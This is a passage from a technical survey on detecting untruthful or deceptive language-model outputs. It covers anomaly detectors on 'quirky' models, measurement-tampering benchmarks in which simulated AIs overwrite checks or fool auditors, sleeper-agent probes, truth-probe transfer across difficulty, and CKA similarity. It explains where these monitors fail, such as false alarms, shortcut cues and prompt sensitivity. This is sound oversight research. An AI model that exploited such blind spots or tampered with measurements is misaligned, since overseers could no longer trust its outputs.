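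If C is a rare but legitimate reason, all of those flags are false alarms. The problem is worse when good behavior on new inputs depends on a reason that never occurred in the trusted data. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the diamond always appeared safe because it was left alone. An AI system that later uses a clever defense to stop a robber has kept the diamond safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this as readily as it would flag tampering with the camera. Hard problems plausibly require steps that easy ones don't, so a detector trained on easy problems could wrongly flag a correct solution in the same way.

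The Alignment Research Center sketches a solution that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defense works, both give good readings because the diamond is safe, a common cause that is absent when a robber fakes both readings. A method that looked for this common cause could accept the new defense and still flag the fakes, but the Center had put the idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

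Mallen and colleagues used a much simpler detector, which doesn't try to explain anything. It works as follows.

1. Train a probe at every layer on Alice's easy items.
2. Turn each item into a list of numbers, one per layer, where each number is that layer's log-odds that the answer is "true".
3. Use the Mahalanobis distance between a new item's list and the lists for Alice's easy items as its anomaly score.

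Suppose there are only two layers, a middle one and a late one. On easy items, each layer's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the two layers' scores is 0.9. An item that scores 1 at both layers has a distance of about 1.0. An item that scores 1 at the middle layer and −1 at the late one has a distance of about 4.5, although neither score is unusual by itself. A model that works out the right answer and then outputs Bob's wrong one could produce the second pattern.

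The detector ranked Bob's hard items above Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to perfect on most datasets. The exceptions were capitals, authors and a set of science questions, where the models' behavior differed less between the two names.

### False alarms on truthful hard items

The AUROC of 0.95 measures how well the detector separates Bob's hard items from Alice's hard items, but a user would have to set the threshold using only trusted easy items. Suppose 99% of Alice's easy items have a distance below 5, so the user flags everything above 5. If Alice's hard items lie between 8 and 12 and Bob's between 13 and 20, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the user flags all the truthful hard items along with the untruthful ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation.

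Some evidence suggests that hard items do shift like this. EleutherAI, the research group that continued the project, plotted the activations of a quirky Mistral 7B in its *mad research update*. On questions about city populations, the direction of greatest variation at layer 16 separated Bob's items from Alice's. The second direction separated Alice's hard items from her easy ones, perhaps because it tracked city size. A detector that measures total distance from the easy items would respond to both differences. The plots don't give a false-alarm rate, and on sentiment questions the easy and hard items didn't separate at that layer.

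When untruthful answers are rare, even a well-placed threshold may flag more truthful items than untruthful ones. Suppose the distances of truthful and untruthful items follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.95, and the user knows enough truthful hard items to set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The detector then catches about 75% of the untruthful items. If 100 out of 10,000 hard items are untruthful, it flags about 75 of them, along with 495 truthful ones.

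### New names and a newer model

A more basic flaw in the original test was that every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by picking up on the unfamiliar name rather than on how the model arrived at its answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted easy items used four of the Alice-like names, and the hard test items used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, detection improved only on modular addition, and in many cases it got much worse.

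They then tried many kinds of detectors on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and more capable model. Some measured where the activations lay. Others used *attribution patching*, a fast estimate of how much the output would change if part of the activations were replaced. This comes closer to measuring mechanism, because it estimates what each part of the network contributes to the answer. The table shows average AUROCs over the datasets. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an item is with how isolated its neighbors are. Quantum entropy also uses the unlabeled test items, to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted items do.

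| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that the more mechanistic features brought no consistent improvement, though they sometimes picked up something different. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations, which is near chance, and 0.957 on attributions. Simply combining the two kinds of features didn't raise the average.

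Llama's overall averages combine very different results on arithmetic and non-arithmetic datasets. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.41 to 0.53 on the five others. On three of the non-arithmetic datasets, the model hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, population and sentiment, but the average detector still performed at about chance on both.

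EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* traces much of the variation to a single quantity, the separation between the two personas at layer $i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\lVert \mu_i^{\text{Alice}} - \mu_i^{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_i)}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompts, and the denominator is the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires labels that show which items are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's outputs, explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation. The group found the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

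The detectors also flagged many of Bob's correct answers. On questions where Alice's and Bob's labels agree, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly higher than its 0.790 on questions where they disagree. A detector of mechanisms should flag these answers, because Bob's rule is a different mechanism even when it gives the right answer. But anyone using such a detector to find wrong answers will also get many flags on correct ones.

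Evidence from larger models is thin. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, report 87.4% accuracy at recovering correct answers from quirky versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, against 75.6% for a direct linear probe. The main reason not to rely on this result is that the method, as described, needs the correct answers it is supposed to recover. It finds the features for each question by comparing prompts that contain the correct answer with prompts that contain wrong ones, and then pushes the activations toward the correct answer. The paper also credits CCS to the wrong researchers and describes the quirky data as 1,200 factual questions, which doesn't match the 12 original datasets.

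### Measurement tampering

Experimenters teach quirky models the truth and a falsehood side by side. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) instead train models only to predict measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. On a trusted set of easy items, the measurements always match the truth. On a harder, untrusted set, tampering sometimes makes all the measurements positive even though the outcome they are meant to measure didn't occur. A good detector gives these fake positives lower scores than real ones.

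One of the four datasets turns the vault story into short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code that may move or replace a diamond object, and three checks then measure the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the protector overwrites the shine and description checks so that they always succeed, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The labels on the easy programs fit both "the diamond is there" and "all three checks succeed", so a model trained on them could learn either, just as it could learn to be a direct translator or a human simulator.

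Training on the easy set sometimes led to the wrong choice. Another dataset consists of stories about AI systems that try either to make a profit or to fool an auditor into thinking they have. Probes trained on trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5 on this dataset, meaning they systematically ranked fake successes above real ones.

A different technique did better by using hard items whose measurements contradict each other. If the camera shows a diamond and the scale doesn't, someone may have tried to tamper and failed, and the contradiction can be noticed without knowing the true outcome. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize such cases and used it to look for successful tampering. It beat the simple baselines on the programs, the stories and a third dataset about edited texts, though on the stories and texts it remained well short of a probe trained on true labels. On the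 fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a function is correct or merely passes its tests, no technique came close to a probe trained on true labels. This task is the most realistic of the four, but the models were poor at predicting even the test results, so the failure may be due to the models as much as the techniques.

### Planted errors and ordinary ones

One objection to the quirky-model results is that planted errors may be unusually easy to find. The cue appears in every anomalous prompt, and all of a model's anomalies on a dataset follow one rule. Mallen and colleagues add that, during fine-tuning, the two personas' knowledge didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They consider it implausible that an ordinary model keeps a readable representation of every persona's beliefs in every context. An error learned in ordinary training might have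 no clear trigger and be mixed up with many other learned behaviors.

The experiment with varied names supports this objection, since part of the original success depended on an obvious cue. A small experiment on image classifiers also supports it. Adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, exploit patterns that a network picked up in ordinary training. According to EleutherAI, a Mahalanobis detector recognized them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on those that still fooled a classifier designed to resist such attacks.

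However, some ordinary errors may also have cues. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model trained partly on low-quality code, which might learn to write insecure programs whenever a prompt resembles that code. Planted errors are also not always easy to detect. Johnston and colleagues adapted a probe that had worked well on "sleeper agents", which other researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger, but it was much less effective on quirky models. A stronger quirk doesn't always make detection easier either. The correlation between quirk strength and AUROC was 0.75 for Llama but only 0.15 for Mistral.

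The objection therefore weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. A detector that catches the wrong answers cued by "Bob" in Mistral may still miss subtler errors elsewhere, but there is little reason to trust a detector with subtler errors if it misses a rule deliberately planted in Llama, on simple questions about reviews and cities. Better tests would use distinctions that arise without being planted. The Alignment Research Center suggests stories in which a character answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because the model has inferred that the character doesn't.

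All of these tests assume that the model switches between mechanisms. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead always use one mechanism, such as the human simulator, that doesn't track the truth but goes wrong only on items people can't label. Quirky models can't represent this case, because Bob's rule gives wrong answers even on easy items, where people can check them.

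## Whether a truth direction found on easy items works on hard ones

The main test on quirky models moved the probe from easy items to hard ones and from a truthful persona to an untruthful one at the same time. Other researchers, working with ordinary language models, fit a probe that separates true from false statements of one kind, then check whether the same direction separates true from false statements of another kind. Most of them vary the subject or the dataset, but one recent study varies the difficulty and keeps the subject fixed.

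Researchers use two standard tests, and both need hidden labels for the hard items. One is to apply a frozen probe to the hard items and calculate its AUROC. The other is to refit a probe on the hard items and measure the angle between the two directions, usually by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_{\text{easy}}, w_{\text{hard}}) = \frac{w_{\text{easy}}^{\top} w_{\text{hard}}}{\lVert w_{\text{easy}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{hard}} \rVert}.$$

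A value of 1 means that the directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.

### Why the angle can mislead

The cosine between two probes' directions depends only on their weights, but how similarly the probes score real items also depends on how the activations vary. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the correlation between them across items is 0.9. One probe uses only the first entry, so its direction is (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, so its direction is (0, 1). The cosine between the directions is 0, but the probes' scores correlate at 0.9, so an item that ranks high on one will usually rank high on the other.

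Two probes can also have a high cosine but give nearly opposite scores. Suppose the two entries are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 10,000, and the probes are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine is 0.98, but their scores correlate at −0.98, because the second entry varies so much that it dominates both scores despite its small weight, and the probes give it opposite signs.

A better measure takes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations into account. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, call it the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

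$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The expression divides the covariance of the two probes' scores by the product of their standard deviations, so it is the correlation between the scores. It equals 0.9 in the first example and −0.98 in the second.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. A linear fit on the covariance-weighted cosine between probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Each activation has 8,192 entries, but the data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions change the plain cosine but have almost no effect on the probes' scores. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine always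 explained at least 95% of the variation, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1%.

The weighted cosine still requires an answer key, because a researcher can compute $\Sigma$ from unlabeled hard items but needs labels to fit $w_{\text{hard}}$. A high correlation with this refitted probe also implies good performance only if the refitted probe is itself good. Ying and colleagues' probes met that condition, with AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on.

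### From one fact to counting

The study that varies difficulty is *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026). They built nine sets of true and false statements and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed to check a statement. The examples below are all true, and some are slightly shortened.

| Task | Example | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
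| F0 | Paris is in France. | One fact |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia. | One fact and a negation |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | A count over two cities |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | A count over five cities |
| F5 | Of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. | Two counts over six cities |
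| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One arithmetic step |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two steps |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Three steps |

All six factual tasks draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so the harder ones don't require more obscure facts. False equations are off by 1 to 10, so a model can't reject them just because the answer is far too large or small. Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they fitted a linear probe at every layer to the activation at the statement's last token, then applied it to all the other tasks. The figures below come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, mostly from layer 25 of 32, but all four models showed the same limit on transfer to harder factual tasks.

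Directions fitted on single facts (F0) carried over well to negated statements (F1) and conjunctions (F2), but did much worse on counting over five or six cities. F3 is a borderline case because it mentions a count, but a model can solve it by checking whether both cities are in the stated country, which is essentially the F2 task. Poulis and colleagues describe F3 as an exception to the counting failure in their main results, but group it with F4 and F5 when they summarize the other models.

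The most informative comparison is between F3 and F4. A probe fitted on F3 has an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe refitted on F4 reaches 0.82. The frozen probe therefore keeps only

$$\frac{0.57 - 0.50}{0.82 - 0.50} \approx 0.22$$

of the refitted probe's advantage over guessing. The activations contain a good deal of information about whether the F4 statements are true, but not along the direction that separates true from false on F3. Someone with labels only for F3 would have a probe that is almost perfect on her own data and nearly useless one step up in difficulty, and nothing in her labeled results would reveal this.

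The shortcut on F3 may explain this. A direction that tracks whether every listed city is in the stated country would separate the F3 statements perfectly. On F4, where the correct count can be any number, the same direction would be almost unrelated to whether a statement is true. Under this explanation, F3 and F4 require different operations, and the truth direction changes with the operation.

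To find out where the difficulty begins, Poulis and colleagues made versions of F4 with three and four cities. A probe fitted and tested on statements with two cities has an AUROC of about 1.0. The AUROC falls to roughly 0.8 with three cities and hardly falls further with four or five. This suggests that the need to count is a more likely cause of the drop than the length of the statement, but they can't rule out length because their harder statements are longer by construction.

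Truth directions for arithmetic similarly worked less well on harder items. A probe fitted on one-step equations did well on other one-step equations, much worse on two-step ones and worse again on three-step ones. A probe fitted on two-step equations still scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

For three-step equations, however, the choice of direction may not be the main obstacle. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe fitted on three-step equations scored only 0.59 on new ones. A researcher with labels could find a much better direction on F4, but not here. The model may not have computed whether the equation was correct, or it may represent the answer in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't detect. Poulis and colleagues probed only that token and didn't analyze the models' own answers, so their results don't distinguish these possibilities.

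### A probe that is reliably backward

A probe can also score perfectly on easy items by tracking something other than truth. From layer 4 onward, probes fitted on F0 separated true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked nearly all of F1's false negated statements above the true ones, for an AUROC close to 0.

A feature for whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. Paris belongs with France and not with Australia, but "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7, and about 33% each at layer 12. In the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share, and there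 the F0 probes worked on F1 as well.

This complicates the choice of layer. For quirky models, Mallen and colleagues' rule was to use the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as at its best layer. For F0, that rule would pick a layer close to 4, where the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Negated statements about cities are easy to label, so a researcher can detect this failure with easy items alone if she includes negations among them.

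### Other changes of subject and dataset

Studies that vary the subject rather than the difficulty have reached conflicting conclusions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred between three datasets of general factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer to other datasets. Most cosine similarities between probe directions were below 0.5, and cosine similarity correlated with transfer performance at 0.59. When the researchers forced probes to use as few activation entries as possible, most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of those entries.

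The failures of transfer are solid evidence, but the geometric argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the 3,584-dimensional space of the study's main model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$, so even a modest value such as 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, can indicate shared structure. Plain cosine and counts of shared entries also have the flaw described earlier. If two entries correlate at 0.9, a sparse probe may use either one, and two probes that use different ones will look unrelated even though their scores agree.

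Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic answers, in which the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though probes trained on one kind of statement hadn't found it.

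Ying and colleagues then removed the shared directions from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. Each new probe was accurate on the kind of statement it was fitted on but close to chance on the others. They conclude that a single model contains truth directions that range from very general to very specific. A probe fitted on one dataset may pick up a mixture of them.

For an easy-trained method, it matters which labels were used to find the general direction. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained partly on labeled examples of sycophantic answers. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. They also built a direction for the seventh task as a weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions, using labels from the seventh to choose the weights, but it still performed worse than a probe trained directly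 on that task. Hard items that nobody can label are always left out of training, as the seventh task was. Training on many kinds of easy items should improve the chance of finding a general direction, but without labels for the hard items, one can't verify that it is general enough to work on them.

A general direction may also have little to do with how the model produces its answers, even if it is useful for reading truth across subjects. Ying and colleagues altered the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and measured the log of the ratio of a right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Most of the specific directions increased this log ratio, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small (0.05 makes the ratio about 5% larger), but they suggest that the model may not rely on the general direction.

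Even superficial changes to how statements are presented can make truth probes perform worse. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found this across probing methods, model families and datasets. The representations were no more robust on questions that the model usually answers correctly, so a model's accuracy on a question doesn't guarantee a stable truth direction for it.

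Switching datasets typically changes the style, the subject and how the wrong answers were written all at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated these factors in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using medical exam questions and four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They had another model rewrite 500 questions in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style.

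| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam questions from a second dataset, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam questions from a third dataset, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the original format barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after), so question format wasn't responsible. Mishra and colleagues think the most likely cause is how the exam's writers composed the wrong answers, but they inferred this by elimination and didn't test it. If they are right, this matters for oversight, because wrong answers to hard problems will often be more plausible than wrong answers to easy ones.

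The same study offers some evidence that obscurity alone doesn't make a truth direction fail. Probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style. The comparison is rough because Mishra and colleagues identified rare diseases by keyword, but it is consistent with Poulis and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning steps are harmful even when the facts are familiar.

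AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it makes these probes look more usable than they are. For one model in Mishra and colleagues' study, the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

Two other studies are more encouraging, within limits. Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a direction that predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. A direction found on trivia questions also worked on every other dataset except GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction were more consistent with each other in more capable models. Poulis and colleagues' results may therefore be too pessimistic about larger models, which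 they didn't test. But better agreement between affirmative and negated statements doesn't show whether a direction will still work on problems that require several steps of reasoning.

### Wording, layers and prompts

A high AUROC on hard items doesn't always show that the model represents truth, because the wording of the statements may reveal the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as short sequences of letters or words. He also defines a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

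$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg calculated floors for a well-known set of truth probes. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the text classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so success on those statements shows little about the model. Transfer was more impressive. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the model's probes reached 97%. With the ceiling set to 1,

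$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94.$$

For an easy-to-hard test, the text classifier should also be trained on easy items and tested on hard ones without retraining. If it does nearly as well as the frozen probe, the easy and hard items share superficial cues, and those cues are a simpler explanation for the probe's success than a stable truth direction. The refitted probe needs a separate baseline, which for F4 is a text classifier trained on F4. If that classifier also reached 0.82, the gap between 0.57 and 0.82 would mean much less.

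A falling score doesn't necessarily mean a representation has got worse either. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. When he made the studies noisier, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 0.78 of the range between them before and 0.82 after. The data had become less informative, and the model was using them about as well as before. This explanation doesn't apply to Poulis and colleagues' arithmetic, because an equation always contains everything needed to check it. The ceiling is therefore 1 at every difficulty, and a low score reflects the model or the probe.

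The choice of layer can bias the comparison between easy and hard items. Choosing the layer where the probe does best on hard items requires their labels, which a real user wouldn't have. Mishra and colleagues did this for writing styles, but for other datasets they kept the layer that was best on the original questions. With other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop for writing style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, which was always smaller than the 0.21 drop on MedMCQA but sometimes larger than the 0.12 drop on MMLU-medical. It is clearest to choose the layer using easy items and also report the results for every layer.

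Prompts can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it, the directions for F0 to F2 became almost orthogonal to those found without them. Probes fitted without the question also lost much of their accuracy on the counting tasks when it was present, so the change was not just an artifact of measuring cosine similarity. Asking the question helped probes fitted on arithmetic work on simple facts, but it didn't make directions from easy factual tasks work on hard ones.

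*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied this dependence more systematically. Its probes concern evaluation awareness (whether a model's activations register that someone is testing it) rather than truth, but they are difference-in-means probes, which researchers often use for truth too. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task texts identical. Two directions from the same pair of framings, fitted on different halves of the items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

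The scores changed too. Among four models of different sizes, the larger ones appeared more aware of being tested with 21 of the pairs and less aware with the other 15. A classifier given only the words in each prompt separated the test set with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score well on it without detecting anything about evaluation. Noël recommends reporting results for many prompts, and estimates that reliably ranking models would take about nine, even under favorable assumptions.

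In an easy-to-hard test, a difference in prompts could look like an effect of difficulty. If school exercises come with a short instruction and research problems with a long one, the frozen probe might fail on the research problems because of the instruction. A good test uses the same instructions for both sets and repeats the comparison with several wordings. Shuffling the training labels is another useful control. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the average AUROC fell to 0.488, which shows that their procedure doesn't produce good scores from arbitrary labels.

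The table below applies when hidden labels are available for the hard items and the researcher has used the same layer and prompts for the easy and hard items.

| Result on the hard items | What one can infer |
|---|---|
| The frozen and refitted probes both do well, and a text classifier doesn't | Truth is readable along the easy direction on these items. The model may not use that direction to produce its answers. |
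| The frozen probe does badly and the refitted one well, as on F4 | The information is present, but the easy items picked out the wrong direction. A direction that works on both sets may still exist. |
| Both probes do badly, as on three-step equations | A linear probe can't read the truth at this layer and token. The model may lack the answer or may represent it elsewhere or in another form. |
| The frozen probe scores far below 0.5, as on negated statements in early layers | The probe tracks a feature whose relation to truth has reversed. |
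| A text classifier trained on easy items does as well as the frozen probe | The score is no evidence of a stable truth direction, because shared wording could explain it. |
| The plain cosine is low, but the frozen probe does well | The two probes probably read correlated features. The low cosine is no reason to distrust the frozen probe. |
| The outcome changes with the layer or the wording of the prompt | A result for a single setting doesn't describe the model in general, and the range of results is more informative. |

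## Measures of similarity between representations

Similarity measures compare two whole sets of activations, rather than testing one direction at a time as a linear probe does. A researcher can use them without labels or deciding in advance which feature matters. The standard measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

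Suppose a researcher runs the same $n$ items through two networks. She stores the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per item, and subtracts each column's mean from it. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum of $(x_i^{\top} x_j)(y_i^{\top} y_j)$ over all pairs of items $i$ and $j$. CKA is therefore high when items that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. It is 1 when the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 when no entry of one set correlates with any entry of the other.

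Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers that had the same design but different random starting weights. A good measure should match each layer of one network to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA did this 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, the best of the older methods.

### Comparing easy items with hard ones

CKA requires corresponding rows of the two matrices to represent the same item. If $X$ contained a model's activations for easy problems and $Y$ its activations for hard ones, corresponding rows would represent unrelated problems, and reordering the rows of $Y$ would change the score. So CKA can't directly compare a model's activations for easy problems with those for hard ones, but several indirect designs are possible.

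If two models' representations are less similar on hard items than on easy ones, this doesn't show that either model's mechanism has changed. A direct translator and a human simulator could represent easy scenes similarly and hard scenes differently, even though each works the same way throughout. Similarity on one dataset may also be a poor guide to similarity on another. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), how well similarity carries over depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

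*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that the two sets of activations can also come from one network with different weights. Researchers can therefore compare a language model with the reward model fine-tuned from it. Calculating CKA separately for school exercises and research proofs would show whether fine-tuning changed the activations more for one than for the other.

Researchers can also measure the angles between the subspaces that easy and hard activations occupy. The $k$ directions along which easy items vary most form the columns of a matrix $Q_{\text{easy}}$, and the same directions computed for hard items form the columns of $Q_{\text{hard}}$. The singular values of $Q_{\text{easy}}^{\top} Q_{\text{hard}}$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. If all of them are 1, the subspaces are identical. For random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the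 average squared cosine is $k/d$, or about 0.012 when $k$ is 50 and $d$ is 4,096. Comparing two random halves of the easy items shows how large the angles get from sampling noise alone.

This design doesn't require the same items in both sets, but it can't show whether truth lies along the same direction within a shared subspace. Truth could lie along the first of 50 directions on easy items and along the second on hard ones, and every angle between the two subspaces would still be zero.

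CKA can be used if each easy problem is paired with a hard one. Each row of $X$ could hold the activations for an easy problem, and the same row of $Y$ those for a harder version, such as the same word problem with larger numbers. But shared names and topics would raise the score, so a control should pair each easy problem with a different hard problem on the same topic. If the control scores nearly as high, the shared topic is enough to explain the original score.

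### What a high score can hide

CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. When two sets of activations share the same uncorrelated dimensions, the formula reduces to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ are the variances of dimension $i$ in the two sets. Suppose nine dimensions have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to truth. A tenth has the value 0.32 for true statements and −0.32 for false ones, which gives it a variance of about 0.1 if the two kinds are equally common. Deleting the tenth dimension and comparing the result with the original gives

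$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9.01}\,\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.9994.$$

A probe could separate true from false perfectly before the truth dimension was deleted and can do no better than guess afterward, yet CKA barely changes. The truth dimension accounted for 1.1% of the total variance, but CKA squares the variances, which reduces that dimension's share to 0.1%. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that changing a single component affects CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance, and confirms this on recordings of brain activity.

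*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found the same weakness in BERT, an early language model. The experimenters deleted components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that varied least, until CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two networks with different random starting weights. They had to delete 97% of the components, by which point a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Another measure, orthogonal Procrustes, reached the same threshold after they had deleted about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was still 70%.

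A low score can also mislead. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing only the leading component of some synthetic activations cut CKA from 1.0 to 0.27. If that component tracked problem length, for example, the low score would not be evidence about how the model represents truth.

Small samples inflate CKA. If two networks produced unrelated random noise in $p$ independent dimensions, their CKA on $n$ items would be roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 items, that is 0.95. Real activations vary along far fewer effective dimensions, so the inflation is smaller. A comparison between difficulty bands should still use the same number of items in each. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Researchers also need to state which version of CKA they used, because *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*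 (2024) shows that different versions give different values on the same data.

### Models that agree when they are wrong

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models with each other on problems of varying difficulty. They used 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems, split equally among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main results come from the 14 smallest models, which form 91 pairs. A problem counted as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

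| Average over pairs of models | CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (201) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (224) | 0.830 |
| Problems that both models got wrong | 0.959 |
| Problems that both models got right | 0.897 |
| All 800 problems, trained models | 0.612 |
| All 800 problems, untrained models | 0.864 |

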